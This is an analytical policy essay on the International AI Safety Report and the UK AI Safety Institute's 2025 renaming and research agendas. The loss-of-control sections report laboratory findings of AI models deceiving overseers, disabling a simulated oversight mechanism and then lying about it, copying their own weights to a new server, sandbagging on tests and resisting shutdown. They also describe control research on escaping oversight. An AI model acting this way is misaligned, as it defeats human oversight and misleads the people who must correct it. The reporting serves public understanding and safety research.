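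Their other reason was that different bodies could cover the broader subjects, particularly a new United Nations scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists human rights, information and democracy as one of the panel's seven areas, but does not mention bias by name. British officials had divided up the work in much the same way before Bletchley. Bengio and colleagues cited the Bletchley Declaration's concern with misuse and control when explaining their focus.

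Signs of this focus had appeared earlier. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), a short update published that October, identified new challenges in biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. The first two fall under misuse and the third under loss of control.

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the report's advisory panel, wanted the interim report to say more about how AI affects information, education and democracy. He also found its tone too negative and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. Panel members, each nominated by a country, could put their views on record if they still disagreed with the near-final text, and only Seoighe did.

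Labour market disruption, unlike bias, has appeared in every edition. The 2024 report cited an estimate that AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. These are jobs in which AI could do or help with some of the tasks, so the figures are not forecasts of job losses. Many economists expected new jobs to replace some or all of the old ones, and the report described a dramatic fall in demand for labour as a "relatively fringe" scenario among economists.

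The International AI Safety Report 2026 repeated the two percentages but included more employment data. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Others found that employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen since late 2022, while that of older workers held steady or grew. A British study found that firms highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts. The report no longer called the pessimistic scenario fringe. It attributed much of the disagreement to differing views on whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people can.

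### How the case for loss of control changed

All three editions state that the AI systems of the day could not cause a loss of control and that experts disagreed about future ones. The 2024 edition described three camps. Some experts thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and some thought it was unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The January 2025 edition changed the third camp's "low-likelihood" risk to a "modest-likelihood" one. The 2026 edition described only two camps. One thought the scenarios were implausible, and the other thought they were likely enough to merit attention, given how severe they could be. These are the writers' summaries, not survey results, so the new wording is weak evidence that expert opinion had changed.

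The evidence changed more clearly. In 2024 much of it was theoretical. Mathematical models of idealised agents suggested that a system pursuing almost any goal would do better if it gathered resources and avoided being switched off, so a capable planner would tend to resist interference. The report identified a weakness in this argument, because most of the models assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers strongly influence the goals of real systems. It also noted that losing control of a system need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

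The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 listed ten abilities that could, in some combination, let an AI system undermine human control, including deception, copying itself and recognising its own situation. OpenAI had tested its o1 models for such abilities or paid others to do so, and one outside group reported that o1 had the basic skills for simple "scheming", or pursuing a goal by evading oversight. The report considered systems capable of causing loss of control unlikely within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case they could not be ruled out.

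In 2026 Bengio and colleagues added opportunity as a third condition alongside ability and disposition, and it depends on where people deploy the system. A customer service chatbot, for example, has fewer ways to copy itself than an agent with access to cloud computing.

The International AI Safety Report also drew on more laboratory results. In one experiment, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. Some models did worse on ability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models had also become better at recognising tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release.

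These results came from artificial settings, often with instructions that encouraged the behaviour, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Agents still lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. But they used evidence published before December 2025, and reported that the length of task an agent could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would more than triple in a year, so their account of agents' limits was likely to date quickly.

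### British influence or shared ideas

Four of the eight outside experts whom the UK government thanked for reviewing the discussion paper went on to work on the interim report. Bengio chaired it, and Arvind Narayanan, Paul Christiano and John McDermid were senior advisers. The introductions to the two documents open with the same sentence. All five organisations that the secretariat thanked for feedback on the interim report were based in Britain, and one was the Institute. The Institute later supplied evidence, including test results on self-copying that appear in the 2026 edition.

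Shared reviewers do not show which way the ideas travelled, though, because Bengio and the others had commented on the government's paper before they began their own. Officials were also drawing on outside research. CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, and CLTR, a think tank on extreme risks, had offered the government a framework for AI risk in August 2023, two months before the discussion paper (CETaS and CLTR, 2023). The worry about loss of control is far older, and the expert report traces it to Alan Turing and other founders of computing.

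Britain probably did not dictate the report's classification, since the writers did not keep the British headings. They moved loss of control under malfunctions, split up societal harms and added subjects such as copyright that had little to do with the summit's focus. The two classifications most likely overlap because officials and writers drew on the same fairly small circle of researchers. Britain's influence is easier to see in the decisions to commission a report, to limit it to the most advanced AI and to have Bengio lead it.

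For the same reason, the report is poor evidence of what the British government, or any other, wanted to prioritise. All three categories pass the naming test in every edition, although only jobs and a few related subjects still represent societal harms in 2026. But researchers, not governments, named them. The test on measures does not apply, because the remit ruled out recommendations. The writers decided to drop bias, and the growing evidence on loss of control does not show that ministers were worried about it.

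The report does show what information ministers had. Its 2026 edition has eight pages on loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, then Britain's minister for AI and online safety, wrote a foreword to that edition about trust, adoption, security and growth, and mentioned none of the three categories.

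## The 2025 renaming from Safety to Security

In February 2025, in the speech in which he renamed the AI Safety Institute, technology secretary Peter Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report as a warning about AI systems that act without anyone directing them. The report's first full edition had come out a few weeks earlier. Much of the early coverage missed the warning because journalists were working from a press release that did not mention loss of control.

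The government explained the new name in four documents over ten days. It issued a press release on 14 February, and Kyle gave a speech at the Munich Security Conference the same day. On 24 February he made a written statement to Parliament and wrote to the Commons science committee. The documents agree about the main risks, but not about whether anything at the Institute was changing.

### What Kyle announced

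The UK government said in its press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these are misuse under the 2023 discussion paper's categories.

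Some of the work was new. The Institute would set up a criminal misuse team to research crime and security with the Home Office, including ways to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. It would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, on the risks from frontier AI.

In the speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the defence laboratory would help assess dual-use science and that he had told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. He said Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them in public. He based his case partly on the Institute's tests, in which AI models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024. Every model the Institute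 had tested was also vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards.

The most criticised line in the press release was that the Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In Munich, Kyle said that the Institute's staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", because they were scientists, not politicians.

### The remit Sunak had described

Sunak, the Institute's founder, had described a broader job for it. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he promised that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. A week later, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government described the most extreme risk as humanity losing control of AI completely. It also said the Institute would provide technical tools for regulation, such as a way to analyse training data for bias. Bias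 had therefore been part of the Institute's planned work, though perhaps a small part.

Kyle's list of security risks, however, was hardly new. In the same 2023 speech, Sunak had warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that criminals could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle repeated all of these except disinformation. He may have left it out because he had just said the Institute did not police speech, and an official body that decides what counts as disinformation can easily look like it does.

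### Loss of control, missing from the press release

Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the Institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the potential for "AI running amok". He had asked its chair, Ian Hogarth, why. The trade publication Computing went further in *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*, reporting that the Institute was giving up work on bias, free speech "and the risks of AI" to focus on cybersecurity and crime.

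The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, similarly argued in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the Institute would now consider only harms with a clear perpetrator. The group thought this was too narrow because AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and people were likely to hand them more and more decisions. It compared studying only misuse to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot was.

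These were fair readings of the press release. Fortune published its article at one minute past midnight London time on 14 February, before Kyle spoke in Munich. In his speech, he listed human control, weapons and cyberattacks among the subjects the Institute's scientists were working on. He then warned that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He was particularly worried about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work.

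Kyle's warning was blunter than anything in Sunak's founding speech. Sunak had quoted AI experts who compared the risk of extinction to pandemics and nuclear war, but he had also called loss of control the least likely danger and said that people need not lose sleep over it. Kyle offered no such reassurance, although he had opened by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists". Hogarth made the same point to journalists that day. *The AI Security era has begun*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes his comment that bad actors were not the only threat to security and that the Institute still took the control of "AGI-like systems" seriously.

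Ten days later, in his letter to the committee, Kyle put the warning in calmer terms, without the word "catastrophic" or the direct reference to control. He said that risks might come from malicious people and "from the models themselves", if nobody was directing them. Nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, he wrote, but the government must not ignore them. He repeated the passage in the written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), and added that the Institute would be "critical to this mission".

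Few people would have seen the letter at the time, because the committee published it on 12 March, almost a month after the first news stories (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). But the speech and the written statement were already public, so a journalist who returned to the subject in late February could have corrected the story.

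The speech makes it fairly clear that by "from the models themselves" Kyle meant loss of control, though the phrase alone could refer to any malfunction. Later ministers were more explicit. In an October 2025 answer, Baroness Lloyd of Effra included "risks from autonomous systems" in her description of the Institute's research (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In an answer that December, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote that the possibility of losing control of advanced AI "warrants close attention" and that the Institute's role was to build evidence on such risks (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

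### The dispute over whether the work changed

Kyle said in the press release that the Institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security "from the start". In a television clip that Brooksl reported for ITN, Kyle suggested that the new name described the work more accurately than the old one. He said that since taking office he had watched the Institute's staff test models for chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and that he wanted to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing".

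Some outsiders agreed. Bhatti wrote in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, a statement for the Center for Data Innovation, that the rebrand "achieves little" because the Institute had always concentrated on extreme risks such as biological weapons. Her agreement carries some weight because she had no wish to defend the government. She wanted the government to turn the Institute into a centre for putting AI to use.

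Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) also wrote in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the Institute's fundamental objectives were unchanged. Their statement is less useful as independent confirmation because they cite only Kyle's department for it, and their employer, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had organised a conference with the Institute three months before the renaming.

The government's own wording makes the claim of continuity harder to accept. In the press release that quotes Kyle as saying the work would not change, officials also described a "reset" and a "revitalised" Institute, and announced that national security and protection from crime would become founding principles of British AI policy "from today". By 24 February Kyle was writing that the same two aims would "continue to be a driving principle", and that the new name reflected priorities the Institute's staff had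 "always focussed on". The wording on bias shifted in a similar way. According to the press release, the Institute "will not" focus on bias, which sounds like a decision. The written statement says its work "doesn't centre on" bias, as if that had already been the case. The letter, sent the same day as the statement, keeps the firmer wording.

The Institute had also done more on societal harms than Hogarth's remark suggests. As Meyer pointed out, it had examined whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias when transport and emergency services used it, and had invited researchers to apply for grants on these subjects. Hogarth was probably right about where most of the effort went, but societal harms had been part of the Institute's job, and the government now ruled out a focus on one of them.

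Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed fast action against criminal misuse but was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, according to a statement Say quoted in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He pointed out that the International AI Safety Report, which Kyle was citing as a warning about future systems, also described bias, discrimination and privacy violations as well-established harms. He thought it unclear whether the government still had a plan for dealing with them. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he also mentioned scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology.

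Kyle replied in the letter and the written statement that his department was handling bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. This answers the complaint that nobody in government would be responsible for bias, but it does not fully answer Birtwistle's wider point about jobs, inequality and the environment. Kyle did not mention these as risks in any of the four documents.

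Transformer offered a different defence, arguing that work on catastrophic risks would go better if it was kept separate from work on bias. It said that heavy pressure on safety advocates in 2023 to include bias and ethics had slowed progress on safety, and that American Republicans who disliked one part of a package would reject all of it. On this view, Britain was returning to catastrophic risk, including loss of control, under a name less likely to provoke opposition. The newsletter still called bias very important, but politically intractable for the near future.

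The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was worried about military use of AI. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. She argued that such systems have security weaknesses of their own and that an adversary might extract the sensitive data used to train them. She feared that officials would scrutinise the systems superficially and approve them too early "under the banner of security".

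The documents give only limited support for this reading. Kyle asked the laboratory to help assess what frontier AI could contribute to dangerous science, which is different from approving AI for military use, and the Institute does not certify systems. Khlaaf's demand that testers stay independent of industry is better supported. The government announced the new name in the same press release as an agreement on using AI in public services with Anthropic, whose models the Institute tests. A separate body, the Sovereign AI unit, had negotiated the agreement, but the unit and the Institute both belonged to Kyle's department.

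### Different meanings of safety and security

People also disagreed because they used the same words differently. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), early work on AI safety dealt with accidents and with future systems that might not share human goals, and treated protection against attackers as a neighbouring field. Others, such as Bengio in the International AI Safety Report, use "AI safety" to cover nearly every harm from AI, including misuse. To someone who thinks of safety as preventing accidents, a move to security seems to abandon work on loss of control. Someone who uses the broader meaning will see a narrowing to part of the subject, but can't tell from the name which part.

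In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the law scholar Rachovitsa (2025) argues that British policy took a "sharp turn". She defines AI security as the protection of AI systems from outside threats and malicious actors, and concludes that the AI Security Institute now deals only with security risks. But Kyle used the word more loosely. In Munich he spoke of risks to people, "their way of life", and the country's sovereignty and stability, all of which a system that escapes human control could threaten without any attacker. The Institute now lists alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience among its research areas, so its work is not limited to security risks as Rachovitsa defines them.

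Her claim about vocabulary is better supported. Politico noticed in February 2025, as Transformer reported, that the Institute had edited the reasons its website gave for testing models. It had changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience", removed mentions of "unequal outcomes" and harm to individual welfare, and replaced "public accountability" with keeping the public "safe and secure". These changes suggest that someone had thought about more than the name. "Impacts" are things AI does to people, for which someone can be blamed, whereas "resilience" is about how well society copes.

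*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the new name removed civil society's concerns from the Institute's scope and so gave affected people less opportunity to challenge it. A minister could also redefine the Institute in a speech, because a ministerial decision, not an act of Parliament, had created it. *Position* (2026) treats the renaming as part of a general move away from checking for catastrophic risk before a model's release, at least as the main focus when governments talk about AI. This account fits the press release better than the Munich speech, in which Kyle defended testing as urgent and brought up catastrophe.

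### Why the government did it

Ministers gave several reasons, and commentators added one that ministers did not give.

The best-documented reason for the renaming is economic growth, which appears in the title of the press release. Kyle described the change as "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy". The reasoning was that businesses and the public will only use AI if they trust it, so research into serious risks would speed up adoption. Labour had strong motives to pursue growth because, as Ritchie and colleagues explain, it had promised the highest sustained growth in the G7 while leaving itself little room to raise taxes or borrow. In March 2026, Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, was still complaining that the government had moved its language from "safety" to "growth" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 26th March 2026*, 2026).

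But Sunak had used much the same argument in 2023 to justify an institute with "Safety" in its name. "The future of AI is safe AI", he said, and he expected leadership in safety to attract jobs and investment. The growth agenda can explain why Labour wanted to reassure people about AI, but it explains less well why Labour dropped the word "safety".

Kyle also said that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, but he cited no survey in any of the four documents. Birtwistle said the narrowing was "out of step with what the public wants and expects", and his statement contains no figures either.

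The argument that the renaming clarified the institute's remit is stronger, because the misuse risks on Kyle's list had also been on Sunak's, and misuse had been one of the two focus areas at Bletchley. But it doesn't explain why the press release left out loss of control, which an accurate description of the institute's work would have included.

Some observers inferred from the circumstances that Britain changed the name to please Washington, a motive ministers did not give. Transformer described the renaming as "primarily" an attempt to win over Donald Trump, who had returned to office in January. Meyer saw Britain falling into lockstep with him, while Ritchie and colleagues wrote only that the change "perhaps" reflected a desire to align Britain's messaging with that of its American allies.

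The circumstances suggest that American politics may have influenced the renaming. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement. Ritchie and colleagues quote Kara Frederick, a conservative technology expert who later joined Trump's White House, as saying that the term "AI safety" was "radioactive in some very conservative circles". According to Rachovitsa, the two governments also unsuccessfully proposed a new name for the international network of AI safety institutes.

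Kyle's line about free speech may be the most telling detail, because it ruled out work that neither Sunak's speech nor the launch announcement had assigned to the Institute. The line was probably meant to reassure people who suspected safety bodies of censorship. American conservatives were prominent among them, but it may also have been aimed at British voters.

Other evidence suggests that Britain was not simply imitating the United States. The United States did not rename its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until June 2025, so Britain moved first, and its new name still implied danger. Around the time of the announcement, Kyle told The Times, in remarks reported by Transformer, that he would make the leading laboratories' voluntary testing agreements compulsory and was confident that Trump would not object. A government concerned only with pleasing Washington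 would have been unlikely to volunteer this plan. American politics probably influenced the wording and timing of the change, but no published document shows this, and there is even less evidence that it changed the Institute's research.

### The announcement under the three tests

The table applies the naming test to Sunak's speech and to the four documents of February 2025.

| Document | Societal harms | Misuse | Loss of control |
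|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak's speech, 26 October 2023 | Yes: bias, misinformation | Yes | Yes: "lose control of AI completely" |
| Press release, 14 February 2025 | Only to exclude bias | Yes | No |
| Munich speech, 14 February 2025 | Only to exclude bias | Yes | Yes: "undermine human control" |
| Letter and written statement, 24 February 2025 | Only to send bias elsewhere | Yes | Yes: "from the models themselves" |

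Work on misuse would clearly continue after the renaming, with a new team and named partners in the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. For loss of control, the only evidence of continued work was Kyle's word. He told the Munich audience that the Institute's scientists wanted to understand the problem, but he announced no team, partner or budget for it. The Institute would no longer work on bias, and Kyle did not say whether it would go on studying other societal harms, such as job losses or harm to the information environment.

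Misuse was the only risk that the government tied to a legal measure. It linked the criminal misuse team to its plan, announced earlier that month, to outlaw the possession of AI tools optimised for making images of child sexual abuse. Kyle offered research on loss of control, and he assured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access".

None of this is good evidence of what the Institute's researchers did next. Research takes months and depends on staff, computing power and access to models, so it may not follow the wording a press office chose for the next day's headlines. The four documents give no staff numbers or spending for any category of risk. Anyone who read only the press release would have concluded that work on loss of control had ended, but the minister told an audience in Munich the same day that it was under way.

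Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said at the time that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on", according to MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. People who do the work can give a very different impression from the press office. *Reflections on AISI*, by a former chief scientist of the Institute who officially started in April 2024, covers about two years there without mentioning the renaming. It describes early research on controlling AI systems, begun when no developer had such protections in place, and its author's gradual move from specialised work to advising most of the Institute's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk. The essay is a fond farewell, its author was still advising the Institute, and the omission proves little, but the author was much closer to the research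 than the press office was.

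## The Institute's research plans from 2023 to 2025

The Institute published three general research plans, in November 2023, February 2024 and May 2025. The first two came out under Rishi Sunak's government and the third under Labour, three months after Peter Kyle renamed the Institute. Comparing them helps separate the effects of the renaming from changes that began earlier. For example, the Institute stopped using "loss of control" as a heading a year before it became the AI Security Institute.

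### Four areas at the founding

In the founding paper of November 2023, the UK government gave the Institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It expected the first evaluations to cover four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, which could help people cause harm on purpose, for example through cybercrime, biological or chemical science, disinformation campaigns or persuasion;
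- societal impacts, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, manipulation, psychological effects and damage to democracy;
- system safety and security, or how well a system's safeguards hold up against people who are determined to break them;
- loss of control, including the ability to deceive human operators or resist their attempts to intervene.

Three of these areas correspond to the categories in the discussion paper published a week earlier. The area on safeguards is about a defence rather than a type of harm. The paper had treated weak safeguards as a technical problem that could worsen many different risks.

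Officials also changed the contents of the categories slightly. They added privacy, which had no sub-heading in the discussion paper. They left jobs out of all four areas, although Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that AI could change labour markets "more quickly than any other technological advance in history".

The founding paper put "both AI safety and security" in scope. It defined AI safety as preventing almost any kind of harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, including physical, psychological, social and economic harm. AI security meant protecting AI systems from attackers. Under these definitions, a terrorist using a chatbot to help make a nerve agent is a safety problem, while a spy stealing the chatbot's code is a security problem.

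Nearly everything on Kyle's 2025 list of security risks would therefore have counted as a safety risk in 2023. The government had widened the meaning of "security" to cover most of what the Institute already did.

### A shorter list in February 2024

By February 2024 the Institute had about two dozen researchers and could not study everything in the founding paper. In its approach to evaluations, it kept the discussion paper's three categories under slightly different names and added safeguards as a fourth area. It chose subjects where the risks were "both significant and plausible" and where it or a partner had the necessary expertise.

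This narrowed misuse to two subjects, chemical and biological capabilities and cyberattacks. Disinformation was no longer on the list, although the Institute had recently examined it as part of its research on cyber misuse. It had asked a language model to invent a social media persona that a disinformation campaign might use. The persona was highly convincing, and the Institute thought a user could produce thousands more with little effort.

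Societal impacts remained a full area of work, led by Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford. His team would study how talking to AI systems affects people and what people use these systems for at home and at work.

The Institute had also begun to study bias. In an experiment it presented at the Bletchley summit, researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model, acting as a friend, suggest careers for them. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose careers because the two paths could lead to different earnings, which would give the bias a measurable cost.

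The Institute planned to build on this experiment with more realistic studies, which it said would focus on psychological effects and on what people come to believe. Its interest may therefore have been moving away from bias before Labour took office. But a 2024 job advert, copied by the job board Jobijoba, still listed "unequal outcomes" among the societal impacts the Institute wanted to study. The Institute removed this phrase, among others, from its website around the time of the renaming.

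### Six domains in May 2025

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, which uses the Institute's usual abbreviation, is far more detailed than the earlier plans. The trade body techUK (2025) reported its release on 6 May. The Institute divided its research on risks into six domains:

- cyber misuse, such as attacks on critical national infrastructure and profitable cybercrime;
- dual-use science, as in the discussion paper;
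- criminal misuse, covering a range of other crimes;
- autonomous systems, which might cause harm without meaningful human oversight;
- societal resilience, or how the country copes as AI spreads through the economy and public life;
- human influence, meaning the use of AI to persuade, manipulate or deceive people.

The Institute also described research on solutions, grouped under safeguards, control and alignment. It also described two programmes to improve how it measures what models can do.

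The table tracks each sub-heading of the discussion paper through the three plans. The paper is also online as the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*. Where a subject fits under more than one heading, the table gives the closest match.

| Sub-heading in the discussion paper | November 2023 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Societal harms:** degraded information environment | Societal impacts | Societal impacts | Societal resilience |
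| **Societal harms:** labour market disruption | Foreword only | No entry, but societal impacts includes AI use at work | Societal resilience |
| **Societal harms:** bias, fairness and representational harms | Societal impacts | Societal impacts | No entry |
| **Misuse:** dual-use science | Dual-use capabilities | Misuse | Dual-use science |
| **Misuse:** cyber | Dual-use capabilities | Misuse | Cyber misuse; partly criminal misuse |
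| **Misuse:** disinformation and influence operations | Dual-use capabilities; societal impacts | No entry, but autonomous systems includes persuasion | Human influence; partly societal resilience |
| **Loss of control:** people hand over decisions | No entry | No entry | Societal resilience; human influence |
| **Loss of control:** systems reduce human control | Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems; control; alignment |

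### Crime and persuasion get their own domains

The Institute's work on misuse grew less than the change from one heading in 2023 to three domains in 2025 suggests. The Institute had already separated chemical and biological risks from cyber risks in February 2024. The addition was criminal misuse, and Kyle had announced a new team for it when he renamed the Institute.

That team's plans were at an early stage, and AISI wrote that it did not yet know which kinds of crime AI was most likely to increase. With other parts of government, it had written requests for criminal help, such as help hiding embezzlement from a company's auditors. Researchers gave many rewordings of these requests to different models and used another model to assess whether each answer gave substantial help. The tests used only text and one request at a time. They measured whether a model would cooperate, but not whether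 its advice would make a crime easier to commit. The Institute planned to study that next by comparing AI's help with what people could find through internet searches.

Child sexual abuse material had been prominent in Kyle's announcement. Three months later the Institute called it an "emerging area" that it was exploring, and did not include it in its descriptions of the six domains. Ministers had announced the work before the Institute had a detailed public plan for it, and the later description does not mean the subject had lost importance.

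Persuasion moved between categories more than any other subject. In the discussion paper, officials covered it twice, as a tool for people who run influence campaigns and as a way for an AI system to gain power over people. The founding paper placed it under both dual-use capabilities and societal impacts. In February 2024 the Institute listed the ability to persuade or deceive people under autonomous systems. The 2025 agenda made the subject a separate domain, called human influence.

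Human influence makes sense as a separate domain because it can lead to several kinds of harm and doesn't belong wholly to any of the three 2023 categories. The Institute planned to study open persuasion, influence that people don't notice, and one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots that could make users easier to manipulate. A company might use such a bond to sell something, and a foreign government might use it to change votes. The Institute also described AI's ability to deceive and manipulate people as a "critical link" in the chain of events that could lead to loss of control.

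Disinformation, which Kyle had left off his list of risks in February, did not return as a separate subject. The human influence domain covers manipulation for political ends, and the societal resilience domain covers the mass spread of AI-generated content. Together they include most of what the discussion paper meant by disinformation.

### How loss of control became "autonomous systems"

AISI was using the new label by January 2024, when its *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute* advertised for a "Loss of Control Evaluations Lead" to build a team. The approach to evaluations, published on 9 February, called the subject "autonomous systems". Neither the Labour government nor the institute's adoption of the word "security" can explain the change, since the general election was still five months away and the renaming a year away.

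The Institute did not publish a reason. The term "autonomous systems" may have appealed partly because it sounds less alarming. It is also a more practical description of what evaluators can study, since they can observe what an AI agent does on its own but not a catastrophe that has not happened.

The older term, "loss of control", still appeared in the text below the headings. The AI Safety Institute wrote in the same February document that it was expanding its research on "the potential for loss of control". The job advert copied by Jobijoba described the autonomous systems work as testing for the precursors of loss of control. On 11 March 2025, less than a month after the renaming, the Institute used the term in a public account of its priorities, *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, which set out its approach to finding technical solutions for misuse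 and loss of control.

The new label did make the boundary with misuse less clear. The advert included harm that begins with a person misusing a system as well as harm that begins with misalignment, and the 2025 agenda has a similar definition. But this overlap was already in the discussion paper, where officials considered a person deliberately giving an AI system a goal that leads it to reduce human control.

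The planned work grew considerably. In 2023, loss of control was one of four areas for evaluation. In May 2025, three of the ten programmes that AISI described dealt mainly with it:

- The autonomous systems team would study whether models are able to escape oversight, and whether they tend to try.
- The control team would look for ways to limit and supervise a system so that it could not do serious harm even if it had bad goals. It would concentrate on AI used inside the companies that develop it, where a system may have access to sensitive code.
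- The alignment team would look for ways to build systems that do not try to cause harm in the first place, beginning with how to make them honest.

AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a narrower agenda for outside researchers seeking alignment grants, makes the same distinction between stopping AI systems that attempt dangerous actions and designing systems that do not attempt them.

The control team wanted its methods to keep working as AI approached artificial general intelligence or even superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. The Institute wrote that no known method could reliably prevent a sufficiently capable system from getting round its safeguards and causing harm. A day after the main agenda came out, the alignment team published a companion post that defined its subject as systems that pursue a course of action which could lead to extreme harm and that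 are "not under human control".

The Institute's 2025 agenda did not repeat the discussion paper's caveat that catastrophic loss of control was hypothetical. A research plan has less need for such a caveat, since researchers can study a danger without claiming that it is likely. Even after its renaming, the Institute planned more work on loss of control than it had in either of its earlier plans.

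Neither of the first two plans has an entry for the gradual handover of decisions to AI. In 2025 the Institute listed "widespread human overreliance on AI systems" under societal resilience, and it began its description of human influence with people who increasingly delegate decisions. Bengio and colleagues took a similar approach in the International AI Safety Report the following year.

### Why job losses passed the selection rule

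The Institute added labour market disruption to its research plans in 2025, as part of its work on societal resilience. It called this "a new research activity for 2025", though it was only partly new. The Institute had worked on societal impacts since its founding, and its 2024 plan already included studying how people use AI at work. But neither earlier plan had treated changes in employment as a risk to study.

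The Institute's main concern was "threats to economic stability", not the hardship of any particular group of workers. It listed these threats alongside unreliable AI advice that damages people's health, markets disrupted by interacting AI agents, and failures in infrastructure that depends on AI. Researchers would first collect figures on AI use and conduct interviews, case studies and field observations, then work with experts on ways to reduce the risks. In a follow-up that July, the AI Security Institute said it would also look for uses of AI that organisations had not approved and study how harm to individuals could grow into a wider crisis.

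The Institute listed several factors behind its choice of subjects, including whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm "or" threaten national security. A few paragraphs later, it described the six domains as risks with the potential to cause such harm "and" threaten national security. If applied as a test, the second wording would exclude harm to jobs unless it also threatened national security.

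Suppose AI allowed companies to cut a fifth of their office staff within two years. Millions of people would lose their income at about the same time, and the government would collect less tax while paying more in benefits. This would clearly be severe and widespread, so it would pass the version with "or". To pass the version with "and", it would also have to threaten national security, perhaps through unrest, which is possible but much harder to argue. The Institute also included emotional attachment to chatbots, an even less obvious threat to national security, so it was probably using "or" in practice.

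Biased outputs are a harder case. If a chatbot steers a teenager away from a career in diplomacy, the teenager may earn less for decades and never find out why. The harm to each person is often moderate and scattered among people who don't know about one another. It is easy to see why officials comparing this harm with sudden mass unemployment would not call it severe.

But the same model may advise millions of teenagers or screen applications for hundreds of employers. In the discussion paper, the UK government had warned that biased decisions in recruitment, lending and healthcare could have profound consequences. The 2025 rule does not specify whether severity means the harm to each person or the total harm. If it means the total, bias could also meet the severity test, so severity alone does not explain why the Institute left bias out.

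In its agenda, the Institute also gave priority to risks that the most advanced AI particularly worsens, and this factor separates the threat to jobs from bias more clearly. A more capable system can do more of people's work, so the threat to jobs grows with each generation of models. Bias is less closely tied to capability. When the Institute repeated an earlier study of stereotypes in AI-generated images, it found that newer models produced better pictures but were still biased. It did not report that the bias had grown.

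The Institute also considered whether a government research body was the best place to work on solutions. This counts somewhat against the Institute studying bias, since the founding paper had already named other organisations working on societal impacts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. But many economists outside government study employment, so this is little reason to treat bias and employment differently.

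A simpler explanation is that the Institute left out bias because the minister told it to. Kyle had announced in February that it would not focus on bias, and AISI acknowledged that it adjusted its research in response to "government and international priorities". It gave no reason of its own for the omission. The selection factors may have made the decision easier to defend, but his instruction alone would have been enough.

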